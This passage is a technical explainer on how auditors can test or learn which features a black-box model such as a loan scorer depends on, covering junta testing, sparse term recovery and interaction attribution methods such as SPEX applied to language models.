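Correlated features also blur what it means for a model to depend on something. Suppose the bank's northern branch handles everyone with a northern postcode and nobody else. The application form records the postcode area and the branch separately, but the postcode determines the branch. The model approves applicants who have a sufficient income, a postcode outside the north and a branch other than the northern one:

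| Sufficient income | Northern postcode | Northern branch | Decision | Does it occur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | approve | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | deny | yes |
| no | no | no | deny | yes |
| no | yes | yes | deny | yes |
| yes | yes | no | deny | never |
| yes | no | yes | deny | never |
| no | yes | no | deny | never |
| no | no | yes | deny | never |

On real applications, a rule that uses only income and postcode matches every decision the model makes, and so does a rule that uses only income and branch. If each feature is instead set by a separate coin toss, all three features are relevant, and every two-feature rule errs on at least 12.5% of inputs. An auditor can prove that the postcode is relevant only by changing it while keeping the branch fixed, which produces an application that doesn't occur in the real data.

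No number of real decisions can show whether a model uses the postcode, the branch or both. The difference still matters, because the bank may later reorganise its branches, and models that had always made the same decision about each applicant would then make different ones.

Correlations matter most when a feature is legally protected. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of redlining, in which lenders left race out of their decisions but used postcodes closely linked to it. Redrawing race would show no influence. The paper's audit therefore changes the other features just enough that nobody can predict race from them, then measures how much the model's accuracy falls.

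For a numerical feature such as income, the audit gives the same value to applicants at the same percentile of their own group. If the 30th percentile is $20,000 in one group and $30,000 in the other, the audit sets both applicants' incomes to $25,000. The adjusted incomes no longer reveal an applicant's group, but they preserve the ranking within it. Adler and colleagues adjust each feature separately, so combinations of features may still reveal the group. Their measure also differs from a junta test because it includes indirect influence. If a model uses only the branch, its output does not depend on the postcode, but the postcode still has an indirect influence on its decisions.

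### Starting from real applications

Distribution-free testing measures distance on real inputs. The auditor doesn't need to know how common each kind of application is, but must be able to draw real applications at random and query the model on any input. The model is now ε-far if every five-feature rule gives a different decision from the model on more than 1% of real applications.

The simplest test in *Distribution-free Junta Testing*, by Chen, Liu and colleagues, changes the adaptive junta test only by starting each pair with a real application instead of one generated by coin tosses. Redrawing the application's unlisted features then gives an input that mixes real and random values.

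This works because, as in the data-minimisation audit, filling in fixed values for the unlisted features turns the model into a function that ignores them. So if the model is ε-far, the decision changes for more than 1% of real applications whichever fixed values the auditor fills in, and therefore also when the values are random. Bshouty's *Almost Optimal Distribution-free Junta Testing* gives this argument, which doubles the lower bound that Chen, Liu and colleagues had proved on the probability of a change. The earlier calculation for the loan model therefore still applies, and the test needs at most 5,808 queries.

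The argument also works if the auditor takes the values of the unlisted features from a second real application instead of tossing coins. Each hybrid then combines two real people's data. This avoids some absurd inputs but not all, since one person's postcode may end up with the other's branch. The binary search then creates further mixtures.

Unrealistic hybrids don't weaken an acceptance, which now concerns how far the model is from five-feature rules on real applications. But a rejection may rest entirely on applicants who don't exist. In the branch example, the lender could truthfully reply that two features explain all its decisions, even though the auditor has proved that three are relevant. The auditor can avoid this dispute by treating postcode and branch as one feature with several values and always changing them together. Looser correlations, such as between age and income, are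 harder to handle this way.

### Making the number of queries independent of n

When the inputs are generated by coin tosses, the auditor can remove the dependence on n by searching over random blocks of features, but the proof that this works assumes the features are independent. With real applications, the auditor has to hold a relevant feature fixed and redraw the rest of its block without knowing which feature is relevant.

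Chen, Liu and colleagues solve this by splitting the block into two random halves. The auditor sets the features outside the block to values at which the block is known to affect the output, then reverses each half in turn. If the block acts like a single feature, the output changes only when the auditor reverses the half containing that feature. The auditor leaves that half alone in the next hybrid and reverses the other. If the block doesn't act like a single feature, the auditor can divide it into two blocks that each contain a relevant feature.

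This test has one-sided error and makes about k²/ε queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. Bshouty reduces the number to O((k/ε) log(k/ε)) by allowing two-sided error. His test uses 2k² blocks, so the relevant features of a k-junta all fall into different blocks with probability at least 2/3. It can then reject as soon as some block doesn't act like a single feature. At a fixed tolerance, his query count is optimal up to a constant factor, because k log k queries are necessary even for coin-tossed inputs. Zhang describes a one-sided test with about k/ε queries, but Bshouty and Haddad's summary of known bounds lists only the k²/ε test as one-sided.

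### Fixing the queries in advance

Chen, Liu and colleagues prove that an auditor who measures distance on real inputs and must submit all queries in one batch needs at least on the order of 2^(k/3) queries, even when the tolerance ε is one third. Ignoring constants, this is about 3 queries for k = 5, 100 for k = 20 and a million for k = 60. The best known method takes about 2ᵏ/ε queries.

The proof compares two models on a random collection of real applications. One model is a junta on k hidden features. The other decides each real application by a coin toss, and gives the same decision to any input that resembles the application and agrees with it on the hidden features. To tell the models apart, the auditor needs two inputs that agree on the hidden features but get different decisions. Two real applications rarely agree on all k. If the auditor changes fewer than 40% of an application's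 features, the new input gets the same decision whenever the hidden features stay the same. If the auditor changes more, at least one hidden feature almost certainly changes. This argument doesn't apply to an adaptive auditor, who can first find the hidden features by binary search, then hold them fixed and change everything else.

One compromise is to let the test abstain when the real inputs don't follow the distribution it assumes. *Testable Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026) studies tests designed for one distribution, such as independent coin tosses, that must also avoid wrong answers on every other distribution. The auditor runs a suitable test on both real and coin-tossed inputs, and abstains if the acceptance rates differ. This avoids checking the assumption directly, because confirming that n features behave like independent coin tosses takes a number of samples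 exponential in n.

For some properties, a test that may abstain needs far fewer queries. To test whether a model approves exactly those applicants who meet every condition on some list, a distribution-free test needs on the order of n^(1/3) queries, while a test that may abstain needs a number that doesn't depend on n. For juntas, adaptive distribution-free tests are already efficient. As of November 2026, nobody knew whether a test that may abstain could test for juntas with a single batch of polynomially many queries.

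### When the auditor cannot choose any input

Sometimes an auditor can't submit hybrids at all. The lender's system may refuse an application whose postcode and branch disagree, or the auditor may have only a file of past applications and decisions. Beretta and colleagues study this sample-only access for any distribution of inputs. The obvious algorithm for the loan model is:

1. Take a random sample of applications with the model's decisions.
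2. For each set of five features, look for two applications that agree on all five but got different decisions. Such a pair rules out the set.
3. If any set survives, accept and name it. Otherwise, reject.

A rejection proves, without using imaginary applicants, that no five-feature rule reproduces the decisions in the file. In the branch example, the algorithm always accepts when the sets have two features. With enough data, income with postcode and income with branch both remain, and the algorithm may return either.

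For k = 5, a file of 5,465 applications can replace the adaptive test's 5,808 queries, provided that the applications are a random sample and the model has not memorised them in training. There are about 3.5 × 10²² five-feature rules. A rule that is wrong on more than 1% of real applications fits all 5,465 in a random sample with probability at most 1.4 × 10⁻²⁴. If every five-feature rule is this inaccurate, the probability that any of them fits is therefore below 5%.

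The same count for k = 20 gives 72 million applications, mainly because each set of 20 features allows 2 to the power of 1,048,576 rules. But the algorithm only needs pairs of applications that contradict each set, not the rule itself, and such pairs appear among far fewer applications. This is the birthday paradox, by which a group of 23 people has an even chance of containing two with the same birthday. Twenty features have about a million combinations of values. If all are equally common, a group of about 1,200 applications has an even chance of containing two that agree on all 20.

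Without such a pair, the auditor learns nothing about a set of features. *On Active and Passive Testing* (Alon, Hod and Weinstein, 2013) uses this fact to prove a minimum number of applications the auditor needs. With fewer than 512 random applications, the probability that any two agree on 20 given features is at most 1/8, so even an auditor who knew the features in advance couldn't reliably distinguish a random rule on them from coin tosses.

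One matching pair is not enough, since both applications may get the same decision and the auditor has to rule out every set of k features at once. Let C(n, k) be the number of these sets. To make the probability of missing any of them small, the auditor needs on the order of log C(n, k) matching pairs per set. A sample of m applications contains about m²/2 pairs, of which a share 2⁻ᵏ match, so m must be on the order of √(2ᵏ log C(n, k)). A small tolerance increases this further. If a model denies everyone except some of the 1% of applicants with a rare feature, most of the sample contains no useful contradictions. Beretta and colleagues prove that the required sample size is, up to a constant factor:

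(1/ε) · (√(2ᵏ log C(n, k)) + log C(n, k))

No algorithm can improve on the obvious one by more than a constant factor, even with two-sided error. The earlier upper bound in *VC Dimension and Distribution-Free Sample-Based Testing* (2020) was k2^(k/2) log(n/k)/ε. For k = 20 in the loan model, ignoring constants, the earlier bound gives 8 million samples and the new one gives about 1 million.

The bound is the same for testing whether k features are enough and for feature selection, which means naming k sufficient features when the model is known to be a k-junta. An auditor who has only samples therefore needs as many for a yes or no answer as for feature selection, whereas with freely chosen queries the yes or no answer takes fewer.

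To prove this, Beretta and colleagues consider rules on k random features that approve exactly half of the combinations. Each rule produces a string of decisions on the sample. If the sample is too small, the rules spread almost evenly over all possible strings, so a random rule's decisions look like a series of coin tosses. Rules on overlapping sets of features can produce the same string more often, which makes the proof harder, but they show that large overlaps are too rare to matter.

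For the loan model at a 1% tolerance, the bounds without their constants are:

| Task | k = 5 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Test with adaptive queries, starting from real applications | 550 | 2,200 |
| Test or name the features from samples | 6,100 | 1 million |
| Learn the rule from samples | 6,200 | 105 million |

With coin-tossed inputs, the adaptive figure for k = 20 is about 2,100, so measuring distance on real inputs adds almost no queries if the auditor can query hybrids. Losing the ability to choose inputs multiplies the number required by several hundred. The constants also matter, since those in the proof by Beretta and colleagues would require about 24 million samples for k = 20 at 95% confidence, while the adaptive test needs at most 25,620 queries.

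### Choosing from a pool of real inputs

An auditor may have many real applications but only be able to obtain decisions for a few of them. *Active Property Testing* (Balcan, Blais and colleagues, 2011) calls this setting active testing. The auditor draws a pool of polynomially many inputs (in n) from the real distribution and chooses which of them to query. Balcan and colleagues had in mind cases where made-up inputs have no answer. For example, a doctor can test a patient for diabetes but can't find out whether the same patient would have it at a different age.

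If the lender has named its five features, a pool of real applications works well. The auditor picks an application at random, then picks a second at random from those with the same values for the five features. If every rule on these features is wrong on more than 1% of real applications, the two decisions differ with probability above 1%, by the same inequality that relates influence to distance. An auditor who sees no difference in 300 pairs can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that some rule on the five features is wrong on at most 1% of real applications. The pool only has to be large enough to contain the matching applications.

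If the claim doesn't name the features, the number of queries needed grows with n again. Suppose the lender claims that a single feature decides everything, and the auditor queries seven applications from a pool where each feature was set by a coin toss. Seven yes/no decisions have 128 possible patterns, and about eight of the 1,000 features match each pattern, so some feature probably matches the decisions whatever they are. Balcan and colleagues prove that choosing cleverly from the pool doesn't avoid this, so testing even a one-feature claim takes on the order of log n queries. Alon and colleagues raise the minimum for k-juntas to the order of k log n, as long as k is small compared with log n.

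Active testing helps more with some other properties. For example, an auditor may want to know whether a model approves applicants in at most d separate ranges of a credit score. Balcan and colleagues show that the number of decisions the auditor needs to see does not depend on d, whereas with samples alone it grows as √d.

### Enough data but not enough time

An auditor with enough samples may still be unable to analyse them. The obvious algorithm checks 8.25 trillion sets for k = 5. At a million sets per second, this takes about 95 days on one processor, or about a day on a hundred. For k = 20 there are 3.4 × 10⁴¹ sets, and one processor would need about 10²⁸ years. The adaptive query test avoids this search because each binary search leads directly to a relevant feature.

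Faster algorithms exist for coin-tossed inputs. *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (2025) cites two that take about n^(0.7k) and n^(0.6k) time. The second, by Gregory Valiant, was still the fastest as of November 2025, according to the survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*. For the loan model, n^(0.6k) is a billion when k = 5 and 10³⁶ when k = 20. With queries, a junta can be learned in time polynomial in n and 2ᵏ.

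For arbitrary distributions, even this improvement is probably impossible. Each pair of applications with different decisions must differ in at least one of the chosen features. Finding k features that separate all such pairs is a version of the set cover problem, which asks for k sets that together contain every item on a list. Beretta and colleagues point out that, if the strong exponential time hypothesis is true, known results on set cover imply that no algorithm can distinguish models close to a k-junta from those more than a third away in time n^(k−γ), for any constant γ > 0. The hypothesis is that no general method for finding a solution to a logical formula is much faster than trying every possibility.

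Queries don't remove the difficulty if the model follows a simple rule only on real inputs. *A strong composition theorem for junta complexity* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2023) considers an auditor who can both query the model and draw real inputs. The auditor must distinguish a model whose decisions on real inputs all follow some rule on r features from one that disagrees with every such rule on more than a third of real inputs. The paper proves that this is NP-hard, so a fast method would also solve a large family of problems that have no known fast solution. It calls the existing distribution-free testers "quite fragile" because they are only guaranteed to accept a model that ignores the other features on every input, including those that never occur.

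The lender in the branch example therefore can't count on passing the fast query test with a claim of two features. It would always pass the slower search through past applications, which has to check fewer than 500,000 pairs among the 1,000 features.

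## Can an auditor certify that features combine in only a few ways?

A model may combine features in a simple way even if it uses hundreds of them and so is not a 5-junta. A traditional credit scorecard, for example, adds a fixed number of points for each answer on the form, so no answer changes the effect of another. An auditor may want to certify that a model works like this, or that only a few small groups of features have joint effects. Suppose the loan model returns a score, which the lender compares with a cutoff. The lender states that the score is a sum of at most 200 terms with at most five features each, so it could involve all 1,000 features.

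### Two ways to write a score as a sum

Any numerical function of yes/no features is a weighted sum of AND terms. An AND term equals 1 if every feature in a certain group is yes, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model uses two features, "owns a home" (x₁) and "has a permanent job" (x₂). It gives 500 points to applicants with neither, 540 to those who only own a home, 530 to those who only have the job, and 590 to those with both. The score is then:

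500 + 40x₁ + 30x₂ + 20x₁x₂

The last 20 points are an interaction, a joint effect on top of the 40 and 30 points that the features add separately. The auditor can calculate it from four queries, as 590 − 540 − 530 + 500. The weight of a group of d features is a similar alternating sum over the 2ᵈ inputs in which every feature outside the group is no. The full list of weights is the function's Möbius transform.

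The Fourier expansion uses parity terms instead. A parity term equals 1 if the number of yeses in its group is even and −1 if it is odd. Its weight is the average, over all inputs, of the function's output multiplied by the term. The rule "x₁ AND x₂" looks quite different in the two expansions:

- in AND terms: x₁x₂
- in parity terms: ¼ − ¼p₁ − ¼p₂ + ¼p₁₂

Here p₁ and p₂ are the parity terms of the single features, and p₁₂ is the parity term of the pair. If both features are yes, p₁ and p₂ are −1 and p₁₂ is 1, so the sum is 1. For the other three inputs, the sum is 0.

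A function's sparsity is its number of terms with non-zero weights, which depends on the expansion. An AND of five features has one AND term but 32 parity terms, and the reverse is true for the parity of five features. The number of AND terms also depends on how the application form words its questions. A rule that requires a no to five questions has 32 AND terms, but only one if the form asks the opposite questions. Switching to the opposite questions doesn't change the number of parity terms, because it only reverses the signs of some weights.

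The degree of a function is the number of features in its largest term. *An upper bound on the number of relevant variables* (Valyuzhenich, 2026) shows that the degree is the same in both expansions, and that a function has degree at most d exactly when it is a sum of d-juntas. A k-junta has at most 2ᵏ terms in either expansion, because only groups of its k relevant features can have a non-zero weight. Conversely, a function with s terms, each with at most d features, has at most sd relevant features.

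If the output is only yes or no, a low degree also limits the number of relevant features, however many terms there are. Wellens (2019), in *A tighter bound on the number of relevant variables*, outlines the proof by Nisan and Szegedy, which uses the probability, for each feature, that reversing it changes the output. In a function of degree d, these probabilities add up to at most d, and each relevant feature contributes at least 1/2ᵈ⁻¹. There are therefore at most d·2ᵈ⁻¹ relevant features, or 80 for degree 5. Valyuzhenich also quotes a newer limit of 4.394·2ᵈ, which is lower only from degree 9 onwards.

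A scorecard with hundreds of features has degree 1, but the approve-or-deny decision made by applying a cutoff to its score generally has a high degree. An auditor who wants to find the terms therefore needs to see the score.

### Finding the terms from exact answers

There are about 8.3 × 10¹² groups of at most five features among 1,000, so the auditor can't check each one. In *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials*, Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026) find the AND terms by group testing. This method was proposed in 1943 to screen soldiers for syphilis by pooling their blood samples, so that one negative result would clear a whole group. Here the auditor tests a block of features by setting them all to no, which removes every term that contains any of them.

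After subtracting the score of the applicant who answers no to everything, the auditor proceeds as follows:

1. Query the input in which every feature is yes. Its score is the total weight of all the terms.
2. Set a block of features to no. The new score is the total weight of the terms that avoid the block, and the fall in the score is the total weight of the terms that use it.
3. Drop either of these two sets of terms if its total is zero. Split the others with further blocks until only one term fits the answers.
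4. Subtract each term found from all later scores.

The last step is necessary because the auditor can remove the terms that use a block but not those that avoid it. The search therefore deals first with the terms that avoid the block.

For example, suppose a model with eight features gives 40 points if feature 2 is yes and another 30 if features 3 and 6 are both yes. The all-yes input scores 70. With features 1 to 4 set to no, the score is 0, so every term uses at least one of these four. With only features 1 and 2 set to no, the score is 30, so terms totaling 30 points use neither feature and terms totaling 40 use at least one. Setting feature 3 to no as well brings the score to 0, so the 30 points depend on feature 3. Similar queries show that they also depend on feature 6 and on no other feature. With only feature 1 set to no, the score is still 70. The known term accounts for 30 of that,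 so the other 40 points don't depend on feature 1 and must depend on feature 2.

The search takes on the order of sd log(n/d) queries. For the loan model, the auditor divides the 1,000 features into five blocks of 200 and can locate a feature within its block by halving the block eight times. Each term takes at most 50 queries, including those that check whether a block contains more features of the same term, so all 200 terms take at most about 10,000.

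Erginbas and colleagues also prove that no method can use far fewer queries. Suppose the weights are whole numbers from 1 to 200. Specifying 200 groups out of 8.3 trillion, with their weights, takes at least 8,583 bits. Every score is a whole number between 0 and 40,000, so each query supplies at most 15.3 bits, and the auditor needs at least 560 queries. In general, the search makes about log s times as many queries as the lower bound.

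The search is fast because a score shows how much weight is left, not just whether any is left. If the answers showed only whether at least one term was present, the number of queries would have to grow as s/d raised to a power proportional to d. Learning also takes many queries for the sparse polynomials over two elements described earlier, where the decision is to approve if an odd number of terms hold. According to *Almost Optimal Proper Learning and Testing Polynomials* (2022), learning one exactly takes at least (n/log s)^(log s) queries if its terms may have any size. For 200 terms and 1,000 features, this is about 10¹⁶ queries.

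Almost every query in the search depends on earlier answers. Erginbas and colleagues also give a version that fixes the blocks in advance. It takes about d times as many queries, but regardless of the number of terms, it needs only on the order of d² log n exchanges with the lender, or about 250 for the loan model. An earlier method, from *Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024), sends all its queries in one batch and still needs only on the order of sd log n queries. Its guarantee assumes that the terms are groups of features chosen independently at random. Real models are unlikely to satisfy this, because features that interact in pairs often reappear together in larger groups.

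The adaptive search avoids that assumption but assumes instead that the weights in a set of terms never cancel. Suppose the lender gives 50 points to applicants who answer yes to exactly one of two questions. Written as AND terms, the score is 50x₁ + 50x₂ − 100x₁x₂. The weights add up to zero, so the all-yes applicant scores the same as the all-no applicant. The search drops all three terms after its first query and reports that the score never changes. Weights drawn at random from a continuous range would almost never cancel, but "exactly one of two" is an ordinary rule. Erginbas and colleagues leave open whether an efficient search can do without the assumption.

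### When the answers are noisy

Some systems give a slightly different score each time the auditor repeats a query, perhaps because they add random noise or because a person has to judge each output. van Doornmalen, Molina and colleagues (2026), in *Tight L∞ Sample Complexity for Low-Degree and Sparse Boolean Polynomials*, calculate how many noisy queries it takes to learn a sum of s parity terms, where s is at most n. The learned formula must be accurate to within ε on every input, with scores scaled to lie between −1 and 1. If the noise has a typical size σ that is not negligible, and δ is the allowed probability of failure, the number of queries is of the order of:

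(σ²/ε²) · (ns² + s log(1/δ))

Without noise, about sn queries are enough for s terms and n features, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 200 terms and 1,000 features, sn is 200,000. If the noise is as large as the tolerance, the figure rises to ns², which is 40 million.

The auditor needs most of these queries to find out which terms are present. On some inputs the errors in all s weights may add up, so the auditor has to measure each weight to within about ε/s. A term with a weight this small contributes only about ε²/(σ²s²) bits of information per query. Identifying its group of features among up to 2ⁿ possibilities takes n bits, so the auditor needs about nσ²s²/ε² queries. Choosing the queries adaptively doesn't help, because a parity term always adds or subtracts its full weight, so no input reveals it better than another.

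If every term has at most five features, identifying a group takes 43 bits instead of up to 1,000. By the same reasoning, the total would probably be closer to 2 million than 40 million.

The method that achieves the bound queries random inputs, estimates every parity weight from the same answers, and keeps the s largest. But there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ parity terms, so the auditor could make all the queries and still never finish the calculation. Kang and colleagues have a faster method for noisy answers that also needs only on the order of sd log n queries. Its proof requires that the terms be randomly placed and that their weights be equal in size and stand out clearly from the noise.

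### Testing for few terms without finding them

An auditor may be able to check whether a few terms are enough without finding them. *Fast Fourier Sparsity Testing* (Yaroslavtsev and Zhou, 2019) gives a way to estimate how far a function is from the nearest weighted sum of s parity terms. If the function's average squared output is 1, the squared weights of its parity terms add up to 1. The best approximation with s terms keeps those with the largest squared weights, and its average squared error is the sum of the remaining squared weights. The test sorts the parity terms into random buckets, measures the total squared weight in each, and adds up the s largest totals.

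For s terms and an error of ε, the test takes about s/ε⁴ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, however many features there are. The auditor can send them all in one batch. The test tolerates small deviations because it estimates a distance. It avoids the exponential number of queries that tolerant junta testing needs, because it doesn't matter which features the largest terms use. But for 200 terms and an error of 0.1, s/ε⁴ is 2 million. For a model with only 1,000 features, learning the terms first may take fewer queries.

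Bao, De and colleagues (2025), in *Testing noisy low-degree polynomials for sparsity*, consider an auditor who can't choose the inputs and instead receives random ones with noisy scores. The auditor knows that the score has degree at most d. The test must accept a sum of s terms and reject any function far from every sum of T terms, where T may be larger than s. There is an exact threshold for T, at or above which the number of samples needed doesn't depend on n. Below it, the auditor needs at least on the order of log n samples, even without noise.

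The threshold arises because functions with different numbers of terms can produce scores with the same distribution. Suppose one model returns the parity term p₁, and another returns p₂ if feature 1 is no and p₃ if it is yes. Written as a sum of parity terms, the second model is ½p₂ + ½p₃ + ½p₁₂ − ½p₁₃. If each feature is set by a fair coin toss, both models return 1 half the time and −1 half the time. An auditor who knew which features to look at could easily tell the models apart, but finding a few features among n takes on the order of log n samples.

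For a single term of degree 2, the threshold is 4. For s terms of degree d, with features set by coin tosses, it is at least 4ᵈ⁻¹s, which is 51,200 for the loan model. A test whose number of queries doesn't depend on n therefore can't reliably distinguish 200 terms from 50,000.

Above the threshold, the test compares the distribution of the scores with the distributions that sums of s terms can produce. A sum of few terms has a limited range, while a function far from every sparse one takes larger values noticeably often. The auditor can correct for noise by using cumulants, summary statistics that add when independent quantities are added. This requires knowing the noise distribution. The features must also be independent and share a known distribution, so the test doesn't apply to real loan applications.

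The result mainly shows what is possible for models with enormous numbers of features. For the loan model, log₂ n is only 10, so the lower bound is no obstacle. For the simplest version of the test, the number of samples proven to be enough doesn't depend on n, but it grows exponentially with a power of s, so it is too large to use for 200 terms.

*Testing Sparse Functions over the Reals* gives a test for numerical features such as income and age, where a term is a product of powers of features. If the score is a polynomial and the answers are exact, an auditor can tell with 2k + 1 queries whether it has at most k terms. The auditor picks a random input, raises all its features to each power from 0 to 2k, and queries the resulting inputs. Each term's contributions to the scores then form a geometric sequence.

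For example, take the score 3xy and the starting point x = 2, y = 5. Raising both values to the powers 0, 1 and 2 gives the inputs (1, 1), (2, 5) and (4, 25), which score 3, 30 and 300. Because there is only one term, the first score times the third equals the square of the second. If we add another term, x, the scores become 4, 32 and 304, and 4 × 304 is 1,216, while 32² is 1,024. To test for k terms, the auditor arranges the scores in a square table with k + 1 rows and checks whether its determinant is zero. Testing for 200 terms takes 401 queries. The method can't work with yes/no features, because raising 0 or 1 to any positive power leaves it unchanged.

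This test is very sensitive to rounding. The version for approximate answers, which also checks that the score is close to a polynomial, makes about d⁵ + d²/ε + dk³ queries, or 40 million for k = 200 terms of degree d = 5. Its guarantee holds only if the answers are accurate to within 2 to the power of −2ⁿ, where n is the number of features. With 1,000 features, a single score would need about 10³⁰¹ binary digits.

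Testing for a plain weighted sum of at most k features is easier and takes about k log k + 1/ε queries. The test requires the rounding error to be smaller than roughly 1/(nk)² of the smallest weight, or one part in 40 billion for k = 200. Scores returned at full computer precision can meet this requirement, but scores rounded to whole points can't.

### Checking a fitted formula on fresh inputs

The methods for finding terms assume that the model is sparse. Yaroslavtsev and Zhou call this one of the main limitations of sparse Fourier methods. If the assumption is wrong, a method may still return a tidy list of 200 terms. The auditor can treat this list as a surrogate, a simple formula meant to stand in for the model, and check it as follows:

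1. Fit a formula with at most 200 terms of at most five features, using any method.
2. Draw new random inputs, independently of those used for the fit, and query the model on them.
3. Count how often the formula misses the model's score by more than a chosen margin, such as 10 points.

As in the earlier check of a disclosed rule, 299 fresh queries without a miss show with 95% confidence that the formula misses on less than 1% of inputs. With 1,000 fresh queries, the auditor can reach the same conclusion even if the formula misses up to four times. The conclusion doesn't depend on assumptions about the model or the fitting method, because the formula was already fixed when the auditor drew the new inputs. The formula also shows that 200 terms are enough for this accuracy.

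The check would quickly expose the failed search for the rule about exactly one of two questions, because the search reported a constant score, which is wrong by 50 points for half of all random applicants. But failing the check rules out only the reported formula. It doesn't show that the model needs many terms, and this model's rule has only three. A rejection by a tester is evidence against every formula of the claimed size.

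The inputs must be new because a flexible formula can match the model perfectly on the inputs it was fitted to and still be wrong. A weighted sum of 1,000 features plus a constant has 1,001 adjustable numbers, so it can almost always reproduce the scores of 1,001 random inputs exactly, whatever the model does. Testing several formulas on the same new inputs causes a milder form of this problem. An auditor who wants to test 20 formulas and keep any that makes no errors needs 597 new queries, compared with 299 for a single formula.

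Researchers usually report a surrogate's fit as R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the score. In small trained models with about 20 features, Kang and colleagues brought R² close to 1 with a few thousand of the roughly one million possible AND terms. Certifying a value of R² takes more queries than counting misses. If no squared error can exceed 1, Hoeffding's inequality implies that 14,979 fresh queries are enough to bound the average squared error to within 0.01 at 95% confidence. But if the variance of the score is 0.04, this margin leaves R² uncertain by 0.25.

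A high R² also allows large errors on unusual inputs. Suppose the main terms give the score a standard deviation of 50 points, and each of 900 other features moves it up or down by half a point. A formula that leaves out these 900 features is typically wrong by about 15 points and has an R² of 0.92. For an applicant whose 900 features all move the score in the same direction, it is wrong by 450 points. Van Doornmalen and colleagues therefore require accuracy on every input, but their guarantees cover only models assumed in advance to be sparse or low-degree. Fresh queries can't replace that assumption, since random inputs will almost never include such an applicant.

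The auditor doesn't have to make up inputs for the check, so it also works on a random sample of real applications that weren't used in the fit. The guarantee then covers real applicants, even if the auditor found the terms using inputs generated by coin tosses. As in the branch example, correlated features may allow several formulas to pass.

The auditor can also apply the lender's cutoff to the formula and compare decisions instead of scores. This works even if the lender supplies the formula and reveals only the decisions.

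## What have these methods found in language models and other neural networks?

The methods for finding interactions need a function of yes/no features, but a language model takes text as input. Researchers therefore fix one text and hide parts of it, which they call masking. Each word becomes a feature whose value is yes if the word is kept and no if a placeholder replaces it. A text of n words has 2ⁿ masked versions, and the model's scores on them form a function of n yes/no features.

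### Masking a text

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", whose six words can be masked in 64 ways. Suppose a model that rates how positive a review is gives this sentence 3 points. It gives 1 point when both "never" and "fails" are masked, −1 when only "fails" is masked, and −2 when only "never" is masked. By itself, "never" lowers the score by 2 and "fails" lowers it by 3, so adding their separate effects would predict 1 − 2 − 3 = −4 for the full sentence. The actual score is 7 points higher, and this difference is the interaction between the two words.

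For a classifier, the score is usually the logit, a raw number that the model later converts into a probability. If the model writes an answer, the researchers record its answer to the full text, then calculate the probability the model assigns to that answer given each masked version. This score can fall a long way even if the model would still give the same answer.

Features can also be sentences, or patches of an image that the researchers blur instead of hiding. In each case, the result applies only to one input, one way of masking it and one score. In the earlier loan model with 64 address features, six other features select which address feature determines the decision. If an auditor keeps those six fixed as context and masks only the address features, the decision depends on one feature, although the whole model depends on 70.

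### Finding interactions in long texts

SPEX looks for the largest parity terms in such a function. It avoids AND terms because calculating the weight of one with five features means adding and subtracting 32 scores, so errors in the scores would build up. The weight of a parity term is an average, in which errors tend to cancel.

SPEX fixes all its masks in advance. The masks sort the parity terms at random into 256 buckets, most of which contain at most one large term. To find the words in a term, SPEX repeats the queries after reversing a chosen set of features in every mask. This changes the sign of the term's contribution if the set contains an odd number of its words. The sets come from an error-correcting code, a tool for recovering messages from noisy signals, and the pattern of signs identifies up to five words. It can still identify a three-word term if two of the signs are wrong.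 For texts with 93 to 215 features, there are 40 such sets, so SPEX makes each query 41 times, once with the original mask and once for each set. With three separate sortings into 256 buckets, this takes 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 model calls per text.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 movie reviews and 200 reading-comprehension questions. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to recognise positive reviews, scored the reviews. A version of Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, answered the questions. For half of these, from a collection called HotpotQA, the features were sentences from Wikipedia articles. For the other half, from a collection called DROP, they were the words of a passage. The researchers then measured R² on 10,000 new random masks per text:

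| Texts | Features | R² of a weighted sum of single features | R² with SPEX | Average number of terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 8–15 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 370 |
| Reviews | 32–63 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 150 |
| Reviews | 256–511 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 100 |
| Reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 82 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.87 | 108 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 73 |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 77 |
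| DROP | 512–1,023 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 36 |

Interactions clearly matter, since SPEX beats the weighted sum in every row. The evidence for sparsity is weaker. SPEX can query all 1,024 masked versions of a ten-word review, and its formulas for the shortest reviews contain on average 37% of all possible terms. For the longest reviews, about 80 terms explain 71% of the variance. The other 29% may come from a few large terms that SPEX missed or from millions of tiny ones.

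Some of the interactions make sense to people. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-sentence interaction that SPEX found consisted of exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as needed to answer the question.

Because SPEX needs only queries, Kang and colleagues could also apply it to GPT-4o mini, a closed model from OpenAI. They altered the trolley problem, a well-known moral puzzle, so that the trolley rolls away from the people on the track, leaving no reason to pull the lever. The model still answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. Using SPEX, they found that both mentions of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model toward the wrong answer. They suggest that the model may be overfitted to the original puzzle.

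### Fitting decision trees first

Tens of thousands of calls for a single text are expensive if the model is large. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, put the cost of SPEX at about 20,000 calls for 100 features and interactions of up to five, which is less than the 31,488 at the main setting in the original experiments. Either number is small compared with the 79 million possible groups. ProxySPEX achieves the same R² with about a tenth as many calls, as follows:

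1. Draw random masks, each hiding about half the features, and record the model's scores.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to these scores. The first decision tree asks whether certain words are visible and predicts a score. Each further tree predicts the errors that the earlier ones leave, and the predictions of all the trees add up.
3. Convert the trees into parity terms.
4. Keep the largest terms and, if it improves the fit, recalculate their weights. In the experiments, about 200 terms were enough to match the R² of the full list.

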